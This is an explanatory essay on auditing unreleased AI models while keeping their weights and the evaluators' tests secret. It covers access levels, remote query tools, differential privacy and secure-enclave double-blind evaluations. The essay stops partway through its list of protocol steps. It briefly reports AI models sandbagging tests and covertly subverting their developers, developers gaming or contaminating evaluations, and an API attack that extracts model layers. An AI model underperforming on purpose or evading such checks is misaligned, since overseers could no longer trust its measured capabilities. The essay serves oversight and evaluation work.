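# Structured transparency: auditing AI models without exposing weights or methods

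## What overseers want to know and what each side wants to keep secret

Structured transparency means sharing information in a way that allows agreed uses and prevents others. A secret ballot, for example, lets the public learn the count without revealing how anyone voted. In AI oversight, the term covers inspections in which an outsider learns the answer to an agreed question about a model and as little else as possible. AI developers keep most technical details of their best models secret, while governments, customers and insurers want someone outside the company to check its safety claims. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and that no uniform rules yet govern such work.

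Suppose a developer has trained a research model but has not released it. The company's engineers use it to write code and run experiments, and the company says this internal use is safe. An overseer, perhaps a government agency, wants to check that claim. The developer will not hand over the model's weights, architecture or training methods. The overseer may not want them either, since holding them would make it a target for thieves and a suspect in any leak.

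### The claims behind the word "safe"

According to NPR, evaluators today test what a system can do, look for problematic behaviour, and assess a company's safety protocols. The overseer of the research model needs all of these findings and must also know which model they describe. The company's statement contains at least five claims.

- A capability score. The developer may say that the model stays below an agreed level on a test of some dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks. The overseer wants the true score, and some reason to believe that the test drew out everything the model can do.
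- The model's identity. A score bears on the in-house model only if that model sat the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers have a motive to swap versions, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the most useful one.
- The training data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest that evaluators could ask what proportion of the data contains dual-use material (knowledge with both harmless and harmful applications) and how much of it slipped past the filters. The answers help to predict what the model may have learned.
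- Use and monitoring. Who may run the model, with which tools and permissions, and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm? Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that harm can come from a model that never reaches a customer, and that audits should therefore cover internal deployment, information security and the way the company makes safety decisions.
- Completeness. The overseer may want to know that the developer's list of models and training runs leaves nothing out. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the records that auditors should see, and such records are one of the few places where an unlisted model might leave a trace.

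Anyone with access to the model and the test can check a score by rerunning the computation. Monitoring is harder to verify because an organisation does it over months, and an afternoon of testing cannot establish that it happens. It is harder still to verify that a list of models is complete, because testing the models on the list cannot prove that no others exist.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors are a real counterpart to this case. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluation group Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not create incentives for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning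 behind it would be detectable. Apollo gets access to selected models and training checkpoints, so its remit does not include checking whether OpenAI's list is complete.

### What developers guard, and why

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer does. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars as of 2025. Anyone who copies the weights and the code to run them has the model and can train away its safeguards. For this reason, people now discuss the theft of weights as a matter of national security as well as trade secrets.

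Activations are the intermediate numbers a model's layers compute for a particular input. Researchers study them for signs of what the model represents internally, such as dishonesty. Gradients measure how much a chosen output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. They are used to train models and to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. Developers keep activations and gradients secret because a patient observer can use them to infer details of the model itself. Charnock and colleagues cite research on recovering internal parameters, embedding layers (which turn word fragments into numbers) and possibly even weights.

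A model's architecture is the type, number and width of its layers and how they connect. Training methods range from the learning algorithm to the engineering that keeps thousands of processors busy. Both are commercially valuable because they let a company do more with the same hardware. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They give the example of FlashAttention, a published way of computing one computationally intensive step in the network, with a claimed speed-up of 7.6 times. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in its paper but left the details out of its GPT-4 report, citing competition.

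Training data costs money to assemble and may contain private or unlawful material, and a developer that keeps it secret is harder to sue for copyright infringement. Details of safeguards are sensitive because an attacker could use them to bypass the safeguards.

Model weights are harder to leak unnoticed than training methods because they fill very large files, and a company can watch its network for a transfer of that size. A training trick may fit in one sentence, which an evaluator can memorize. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take proprietary knowledge to rivals. One of Reuters' sources added that the information an outsider needs to judge risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. Filtering outgoing data does little to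 address that overlap.

### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) supplied the terms that most later work uses. With black-box access, the evaluator writes inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as some activations or the probabilities behind each word. White-box access includes all weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests.

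The tests an evaluator can run depend on the type of access. A black-box evaluator can run question sets and try attacks. Gradient-based attacks, the study of internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities all require more access. Checking claims about the contents of the training data or the company's methods requires outside-the-box access, even if the evaluator can fully inspect the network.

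Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison, this permits every test that full white-box access permits. That is the whole aim of structured transparency applied to weights, though it remains an open question whether anyone can build such an arrangement for the largest models.

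How much access an audit needs remains in dispute. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, and that each stronger form of access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. It also claims that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the system behind the interface is the one in use, and only for the inputs that were tested. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. This is a serious gap for the research model, because its engineers will give it long, odd, unrepeatable tasks for months, and a sample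 of test questions reveals little about rare behaviour in such work.

The meanings of the labels have also changed. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while the 2024 comparison lists it only under white-box and de facto white-box access. A report that says only "grey-box" therefore doesn't make clear whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model, and an itemised list is more useful. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, listed what it was given to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: the final version and a "railfree" version through the company's interface, the raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before it answers), a setup guide, and answers to a questionnaire on key claims. Under the newer scheme, all the model access in that list is still black-box.

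Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate dimensions and combine model access and information into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Too little time can undo the benefit of any level. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

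### Why sharing less is hard

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) start from the desired result: who should be able to know what, when, and what they should be able to do with the knowledge. Types of access, by contrast, describe what an evaluator receives. An arrangement has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces the flow of information the parties set in advance. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets its handler learn that a bag is safe without learning anything about the clothes in it.

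They name three obstacles to such precision, and *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) lists a fourth. All four arise in the case of the research model.

The copy problem is that anyone who receives information gains control over how it is used. If the developer sends the weights to the overseer, a contract can set penalties for misuse, but the developer cannot take the weights back.

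The bundling problem is that the information someone needs usually comes with information they don't need. A barman checking a driver's licence needs only the customer's age but also sees the name and address, because a birth date cut out of the card would prove nothing. Logs of how engineers use the research model pose the same problem, because they would show whether monitoring works but also reveal the company's unpublished research.

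The edit problem, added in 2023, is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on. The developer could delete a week of embarrassing records from the logs, or change the model the day after the test.

The recursive oversight problem arises when a trusted inspector sees everything and reports only the answer. The inspector becomes another party who knows enough to do harm, and so also needs oversight.

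### The five components

Trask and colleagues break a well-designed information flow into five components and explain them by comparison with a letter. Suppose the overseer's evaluator runs a secret test on the research model. The inputs are the weights and the test questions, and the output is a score.

Input privacy (the envelope) means that the computation uses both sides' inputs without either side seeing the other's. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a processor, can provide it, as can cryptographic methods. Homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted data, but it takes heavy computation even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation splits the work among several parties, but it requires a lot of communication between them.

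Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the inputs. A single pass or fail reveals very little about a model's weights, but thousands of word probabilities can reveal the width of the network. The best-known tool is differential privacy, a family of techniques that strictly limit what a published statistic can reveal about any one record. It suits a census, which hides each person's record among many others, better than it suits an evaluation of a single model.

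Input verification (the signature) lets the overseer confirm where the inputs came from. Here it would show that the tested weights belong to the research model, not a less dangerous related model.

Output verification shows that the score came from running the agreed test on the specified inputs. Without it, a developer that operates the machines could alter the evaluation code or make up the score.

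Flow governance (for example, a safe that only the recipient can open) determines who may change the arrangement. The design must specify whose consent is needed to add a question, rerun a failed test or publish a result. Bluemke and colleagues suggest spreading control over several outside parties, so that access to an especially sensitive model needs approval from all of them.

Privacy and verification conflict because verifying something usually requires looking at it. Newer tools are meant to reduce this conflict, but the framework still leaves out two of the overseer's concerns. First, verifying an input covers only the model the developer submitted, not any it never disclosed. Second, the framework takes the desired information flow as given. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an ideal flow always raises the question "ideal for whom?" A developer could satisfy all five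 components by choosing a harmless question and answering it with flawless cryptography.

### When each side needs what the other hides

The evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret. If they reach the developer, they may end up in the training data of the next model, whose score will then partly reflect memorisation. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves. Methods need protection too. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the emission controls ran. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is under way and controls the model throughout.

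They set the conflict out in set notation. Let M be the model owner and E the evaluator, with information I_M and I_E, which may overlap. Each has a private set, P_M ⊂ I_M and P_E ⊂ I_E, that it wants to keep from the other, so that P_M ∩ I_E = ∅ and P_E ∩ I_M = ∅. Each also requires something that the other holds: R_E ⊂ I_M is what the evaluator needs from the owner, and R_M ⊂ I_E is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists when

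P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ or P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

and a mutual privacy problem exists when both intersections are nonempty. (The paper's gloss in words on P_M ∩ R_E swaps the two parties. The symbols say that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide.) "Information" is meant broadly here, and includes know-how, access to models and datasets, and assurances that what the other side supplies is accurate.

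For the research model, suppose the developer holds the weights w, a breakdown of the training data d and a version label v. The evaluator holds the test questions q and a live log a of everything its staff run on the model. The developer wants to keep the weights and the breakdown secret, so P_M = {w, d}. The evaluator needs the breakdown to interpret the score and the label to know what it tested, so R_E = {d, v}. The developer wants the log to make sure nobody is trying to extract the weights, so R_M = {a}. But the log contains the test questions, so the evaluator wants to keep both secret, and P_E = {q, a}. Since P_M ∩ R_E = {d} and P_E ∩ R_M = {a}, each side wants something the other wants to hide. The developer's request for the log is a reasonable security measure, but it would also reveal the questions, which the developer never asked for.

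Some people dispute that evaluators should hide their work from developers. After an early outside audit of an Anthropic model, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues agree that developers often know best how to test their own models. But they argue that giving evaluators deeper access would bring much of the same benefit and keep them independent, though evaluators would have to rediscover some of what developers already know. This argument is stronger when the developer has a stake in a good result, such as when it has already declared the model safe.

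The notation treats each item as either shared or withheld, but conflicts can usually be resolved by sharing a substitute that reveals less. An arbitrary identifier can replace a version label that would reveal technical details. Answers to a few agreed questions may be enough in place of the full breakdown d, as may proof that the evaluator ran only permitted operations in place of the log a. A neutral intermediary who sees everything could prepare these substitutes by hand, but that brings back the recursive oversight problem. Bucknall and colleagues surveyed the technical proposals in 2025 and found that most protected the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's.

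Developers, evaluators and researchers have proposed five main ways to run this kind of inspection. The methods differ most in whom or what the overseer has to trust.

| Position | Whom or what the overseer must trust |
|---|---|
| Remote access through the developer's own interface | The developer, to connect the right model and not to exploit the test questions it can see |
| A secure enclave that hides the model and the test from each other | The chip maker, the enclave's software and the physical security of the machine |
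| Mathematical proofs about secret weights | The cryptography and its implementation, and the link between the proven model and the one in use |
| Outside evaluators placed inside the company | The evaluators' discretion and independence, and the developer's choice of what to show them |
| Audits of the developer's controls over unreleased models | The auditor's judgement, and the records and staff statements that the developer supplies |

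## The case for remote access through the developer's own interface

A developer that uses a model in-house already runs it on its own servers and has a way for staff to send it work. Supporters of remote access argue that an outside evaluator needs little more than an account on that system. The evaluator sends questions and the developer's machines compute the answers, so nobody has to install special hardware or travel to a secure building. The weights stay on the developer's servers, which Charnock and colleagues say could make even some of the deeper kinds of access less risky to offer.

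An evaluator can use such a system to question the model itself, or to question the records that the developer keeps about it.

### Testing an unreleased model through an API

An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that one program can send to another, usually over a network. To give an evaluator access, the developer connects the research model to an address that accepts requests, then issues the evaluator an account that expires when the test period ends. The evaluator's software sends a prompt, and the developer's servers run the model and return the text it produces. If a task takes many steps, such as breaking into a practice network, the evaluator's software carries out the model's commands on a test machine and sends the results back as the next prompt. The evaluator then scores the outcome and repeats the task to see how much the score varies.

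The value of API access depends heavily on which version of the model is behind it. In a public product, refusals and filters can hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. Charnock and colleagues list several alternatives that a developer can offer without exposing any internals. One is a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Others are checkpoints saved during training, and the finished model with its safety classifiers (the programs that screen prompts and answers) switched off. The raw chain of thought helps auditors tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol used this kind of access.

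An API can also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word fragment. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability 0.3. An evaluator who sees only the answers might ask ten times and see two, three or four correct ones, while an evaluator who sees the log-probabilities can get the 0.3 from a single request. Log-probabilities save fewer requests on long tasks, where success depends on thousands of choices in a row.

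### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels in January 2026 so that developers, evaluators and governments could describe such arrangements in the same terms. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text and chain of thought from the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version, with classifiers on or off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; statements about internal test results; design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models that pose low systemic risk |
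| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds settings for tools and data connections, and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and full access to the classifiers | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and rules for employee access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or cases where release depends on the result |

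The European Union's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

The levels include less information than their names imply. AL2 is supposed to come with "substantial" information, but it includes no more about training data than AL1 does, because no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more. An evaluator with AL2 access to the research model still wouldn't learn how much dual-use material the developer's filters had missed.

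When Charnock and colleagues wrote, evaluators typically had black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought. They received limited and often unverifiable information, and usually had too little time to meet even AL1. In one case OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, rather than the results themselves. Parts of AL2 did exist, since OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American governments' AI institutes several versions of their safeguards, with details of known weaknesses. But no outside evaluator was publicly known to have piloted white-box access to a closed model. Charnock and colleagues think existing legal and technical safeguards put AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

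### Sending code to the records

An auditor can't find out how often the research model's monitor raised an alarm last month, or what the engineers did about it, by talking to the model. The developer could build an API for its logs, but the UK government's case study *OpenMined* points out that a company that builds the interface also decides which audits it supports, and can reject any others as too expensive.

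OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, created a free tool called PySyft to let evaluators write their own questions as code. OpenMined's 2023 guide, *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, demonstrates the tool on a small log of prompts and responses from GPT-2, an early language model.

1. The developer sets up a server and loads the real log. It also loads mock data, a table with the same columns and types but invented values.
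2. The evaluator opens an account, downloads the mock data and writes a program that works on it. In the guide, the program measures how toxic the model's responses are.
3. The evaluator submits the program and a description of the project.
4. The developer reads the code, tries it on the mock data and may ask for changes.
5. If the developer approves, the program runs on the real log and the evaluator downloads the answer without ever seeing the log.

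OpenMined compares remote access through PySyft with the research centres where the US government keeps sensitive statistics. A researcher there enters a secure building without any electronics, writes an analysis and leaves without the results. An employee sends the results on after a review. PySyft also requires a review, but the researcher doesn't have to travel.

The developer keeps a lot of power in this arrangement. In the guide's example, the developer runs the program on the real log and looks at the result before accepting the request, so it could refuse a question because it disliked the answer. OpenMined also acknowledges that, in the simplest setup, the evaluator must trust that the developer has not faked or swapped the log. It proposes more complex setups to verify this.

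### The Christchurch Call pilots

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies that aims to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its members wanted outsiders to study the algorithms that choose what each user sees, but the records involved contain personal data and trade secrets. The coalition therefore set up a project to develop and test PySyft, and Microsoft pledged $500,000 to the research, according to OpenMined. OpenMined installed the software at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video platform, and four external researchers had queried both by the time the project ended in November 2023.

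Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, studied about 70 million rows of data supplied by LinkedIn. Each row recorded the top post in a user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, a project whose privacy software the researchers used. They asked whether viewing activity differed between industries and how the choice of algorithm affected job advertisements. They report that technology, finance and law appeared two to three times as often as their share of US employment would predict, and present this as evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias. But the comparison mainly shows who is active on LinkedIn, and the algorithm may have had little to do with the result.

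Dailymotion supplied 10 million recommendation records, including an internal score for how violent or sexual each video was. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that researchers found the company's algorithms did not disproportionately promote violent or sexual videos. Wagh and colleagues report that the main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while two others handled only videos that scored below 0.5. The main algorithm also gave 75% of its recommendations to the top 10% of videos, compared with 25% for LinkedIn's AI-based ranking.

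The pilots showed that two companies would let outsiders analyse production records and publish the results. Beers and Toner say the arrangement avoided an extensive legal review, and OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* claims it removed legal liability from the researchers, who never saw the raw data. However, much of the evidence comes from OpenMined, which built the tool. Wagh and colleagues' paper lists all four people who wrote the technical report on the pilots as affiliated with OpenMined.

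LinkedIn's mock data was small and followed a bell curve, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. The researchers ran into unexpected problems when they moved their code to the real data, and had to send further queries, which take time and reduce privacy, to learn what the data looked like.

### How differential privacy limits leakage

Even a total can reveal information about one person. Suppose an evaluator asks how many users saw a job advertisement and receives 1,001. If the evaluator then asks for the same count without one named user and receives 1,000, that user must have seen the advertisement.

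Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, as Partnership on AI explains. The usual definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, any given answer is almost equally likely whether or not the data includes a person's record, so the answer reveals little about that person.

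One person can change a count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the standard method adds noise to the count of 1,001 from the bell-like Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The published number then falls within 6 of the truth about 95% of the time, an error of roughly 0.6%. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, someone who gave even odds that the named user was in the count can become at most 62% sure after seeing the answer. But the values of ε add up over repeated questions. Ten such answers bring the total to 5, and the guarantee then allows that person to become more than 99% sure. Data owners therefore set a privacy budget, a cap on the total ε.

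LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget for each query, according to OpenDP. The strength of the protection depends on the size of that budget, ε, which Wagh and colleagues do not give. It also depends on whether the managers capped the total across queries, and on whether the noise was large enough to hide all of a frequent user's sessions or only one row. Accounts of Dailymotion differ. The UK government's case study says that queries came with differential privacy and does not exempt either platform. Wagh and colleagues say that Dailymotion chose manual approval of each query instead, though they also mention a differentially private calculation on its data.

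Noise makes audits less precise, but often by a manageable amount. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann calculated in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2022) that, for one measure of fairness, a private audit typically needs four times as many samples as a non-private one, and at most 6.34 times as many. A platform with millions of records can supply them. But the overseer of the research model may care about three serious alarms in a month, and noise of plus or minus 6 would make that count useless.

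Differential privacy also does not protect a company's design, because the noise it adds to hide individual users would not hide findings about how the system works. One such finding was that two Dailymotion algorithms handled only videos below a certain score. Dailymotion's protection against such disclosures was its right to refuse them.

### The developer sees the questions

In both forms of remote access, evaluators reveal their methods to the developer they are auditing. Prompts reach the developer's servers in readable form, so their secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to study them or train on them. Approved queries reveal more, since the developer must read the code to approve it. Evaluators can write new questions for every test, but that takes time and makes scores harder to compare between models. They also have to trust that the developer has connected the right model.

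Beers and Toner report that OpenMined is working on ways to keep a researcher's code private. A developer is willing to load the data because it can read the code before approving it. If it couldn't, something else would have to limit what the code could send out. OpenMined has also tried a secure enclave that hides the test data from the developer.

A separate problem is that developers could reject any question in the deployments Beers and Toner describe. Beers and Toner suggest legislation that requires companies to accept important research, and cite a proposed US law that would make social media platforms open internal information to projects vetted by the National Science Foundation.

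### What answers miss and what they give away

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box tests are not enough, and later experiments on models with public weights support this. Charnock and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2025) and Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) as evidence that attacks on a model's internals can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompts miss. They also cite work by Taylor and colleagues (2025) suggesting that activations may help reveal sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Without similar tests on closed models, nobody outside the companies knows how much black-box evaluations of those models miss.

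Supporters of remote access can reply that an API need not be limited to text. A developer could let evaluators fine-tune the research model or read some of its activations without sending them the weights. But more detailed answers reveal more about the model.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could extract parts of commercial models through ordinary APIs. The researchers used the probabilities the APIs returned to infer the width of several OpenAI models, which often indicates a model's overall size. They also recovered the complete final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. They did not obtain the rest of any model. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

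AL2 includes log-probabilities, so a developer that offers it to evaluators has to accept some of this risk or control it. A contract and a record of every request would deter an evaluator from collecting enough answers to reconstruct a layer. The developer could instead do the calculation itself and return only the final score. That would leak very little about the model, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer's result.

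## The case for secure enclaves that hide the model and the test from each other

Testing a model through an API exposes the evaluator's questions, and handing over the weights exposes the model. OpenMined and Google DeepMind argue that an evaluation no longer has to expose either one. In what they call a double-blind evaluation, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions to a secure enclave that neither can look inside. The test runs there, and only the agreed result comes out.

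### Why evaluators hide their tests

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model that has trained on the test questions to a student who has peeked at the exam. Suppose a model could answer 40% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. It gets that quarter right, plus 40% of the rest, and scores 55%.

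*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of this problem, known as contamination. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models, so the error may be worst for the models that overseers care about most.

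A developer can also deliberately tune a model to a test. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. On a test of dangerous skills, a developer may be tempted to lower the score instead. If it knew the questions about breaking into networks, it could train the research model to refuse them or answer them badly without removing the underlying skill.

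Keeping the test secret doesn't stop every kind of gaming. Trask and colleagues also cite a finding that one company tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and then published the top scorer. If 27 equally good variants take a test on which chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 4 points above the average through luck alone. A company could do this with a test it had never read, so the evaluator also has to limit the number of attempts or publish every score.

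Evaluators who test models on hazardous subjects have to protect the answers as well as the questions. *Hashmarks Privacy Preserving Benchmarks for High Stakes AI* explores how to score models on tests written by experts in dual-use research without exposing unnecessary details of the correct answers.

Governments also want unseen tests. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous dual-use applications that Scale AI developed with the US government's centre for AI standards and evaluation. Scale's head of policy said that models overfit to widely distributed tests, and that the questions had to be new to every model. But Scale has already run DualChem on roughly 30 frontier models. If it tested any closed models through an ordinary API, the developers of those models have received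 the questions.

Evaluators can already ask for a contract, or for a "zero-logging" arrangement in which the developer keeps no record of their prompts. Isaac and colleagues say that such safeguards have long kept outside prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues worry that prompts could accidentally end up in a later round of training. They don't describe a case of this happening under a zero-logging agreement, but an evaluator would have trouble noticing one.

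Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private tests raise trust issues of their own. When the questions and answers are hidden, neither the developer nor the public can check whether a question was ambiguous or a grader made a mistake.

### How an enclave works

Enclaves protect people who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. Without an enclave, the company could read anything in its machines' memory, or run a different program from the one the customer sent and return false results. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave guards against both.

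The protection starts when the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing statements and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so an outsider can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, outsiders can no longer rely on this check.

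The chip makes a separate key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A cloud employee who removed the memory or the disk would find only scrambled data.

Encryption does not stop a malicious program inside the enclave from copying the weights to another machine. The operating system might also let an administrator log in and change the code after everyone had checked it. The parties therefore have to agree on all the software in the enclave, from the firmware that starts the machine to the program that runs the test. They use versions that don't support remote login, a keyboard or a screen, and that tightly limit outgoing messages. Engineers call all this software the trusted computing base, and a flaw in any layer of it could expose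 the model or the test.

The enclave uses hashes to prove which software it is running. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing one character of the file produces a different number. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, a process called measurement. The chip signs the measurements in an attestation report, which the cloud company can't forge because it doesn't have the chip's private key.

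A measurement shows that the enclave is running a fixed piece of software, but not what that software does. Reproducible builds let outsiders find out. The programmers publish their source code and a build process that produces exactly the same file every time, so anyone can read the code, build it, hash the result and compare the hash with the measurement in the report. An evaluator that lacks the staff to do this can rely on someone else's rebuild, and one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a substituted program.

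An old report could hide a recent change, so each party sends the enclave a nonce, a number made up for this one check. The chip includes the nonce in the report it signs, which shows that the report is fresh. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each party uses that key to set up its encrypted connection, so its data can reach only the enclave that the report describes.

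The evaluator of the research model would check the signature, the nonce and every measurement, and send its questions only if all of them matched. The developer would make the same checks before sending the weights, so neither would have to take the other's word.

Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers of the software, because the processors' internal code is closed. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since attestation already depends on the same company's keys. They add that the closed code is identical for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to target one victim, and that a party can reject any version it considers too old. They claim only that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees, although past attacks on enclaves have exploited flaws in the hardware instead.

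Companies already run language models this way for other purposes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a model inside an Intel enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Anthropic has published an approach to running models that also keeps users' prompts private. Trask and colleagues report that MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in a Google Cloud enclave.

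### How two parties share one enclave

A basic enclave protects a customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation has to protect two users of the same enclave from each other.

Trask and colleagues start with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check that the attestation report matches it, and then send in their balances. The millionaire who started the enclave gains no advantage, because he can't see inside it either.

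The answer still reveals something. If a millionaire with $3 million learns that she is the poorer of the two, she also learns that the other has more than $3 million. The enclave provides input privacy, but the parties have to arrange output privacy themselves.

The millionaires can also read every line of the program before they agree to it, but a developer and an evaluator may be unable to show each other their code. The code that runs the research model would reveal its architecture, and the scoring code might reveal what the evaluator looks for. If each side has to approve code it can't read, the evaluator might approve a program that sends the test questions to the developer.

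A neural network program consists largely of standard operations from public libraries such as PyTorch, like adding and multiplying tables of numbers. The trade secret is how the developer combines them. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code and use a tool called syft-restrict to confirm that they call only operations on an agreed allow-list. The list excludes anything that can contact a network or write data somewhere it could escape from. If no operation on the list can send data out of the enclave, no sequence of them can either. The evaluator gets good evidence that the hidden code can't leak the test questions, without learning the model's architecture. The evaluator can black out parts of its own code in the same way.

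The official result could still leak the weights. Hidden scoring code could use ordinary arithmetic to encode some of them in the digits of the score. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's allow-list should also exclude operations that leak intellectual property, but a program can encode almost anything with addition and multiplication. Keeping the result small is a more dependable protection. A percentage with two decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it can carry only about 13 bits of information, a negligible part of a model with billions of weights. A thousand long written answers could carry far more.

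### The double-blind protocol

Trask and colleagues describe seven steps, in which OpenMined's PySyft handles the submissions and approvals. For the research model, the steps would be as follows.

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code. They confirm that they want to work together.
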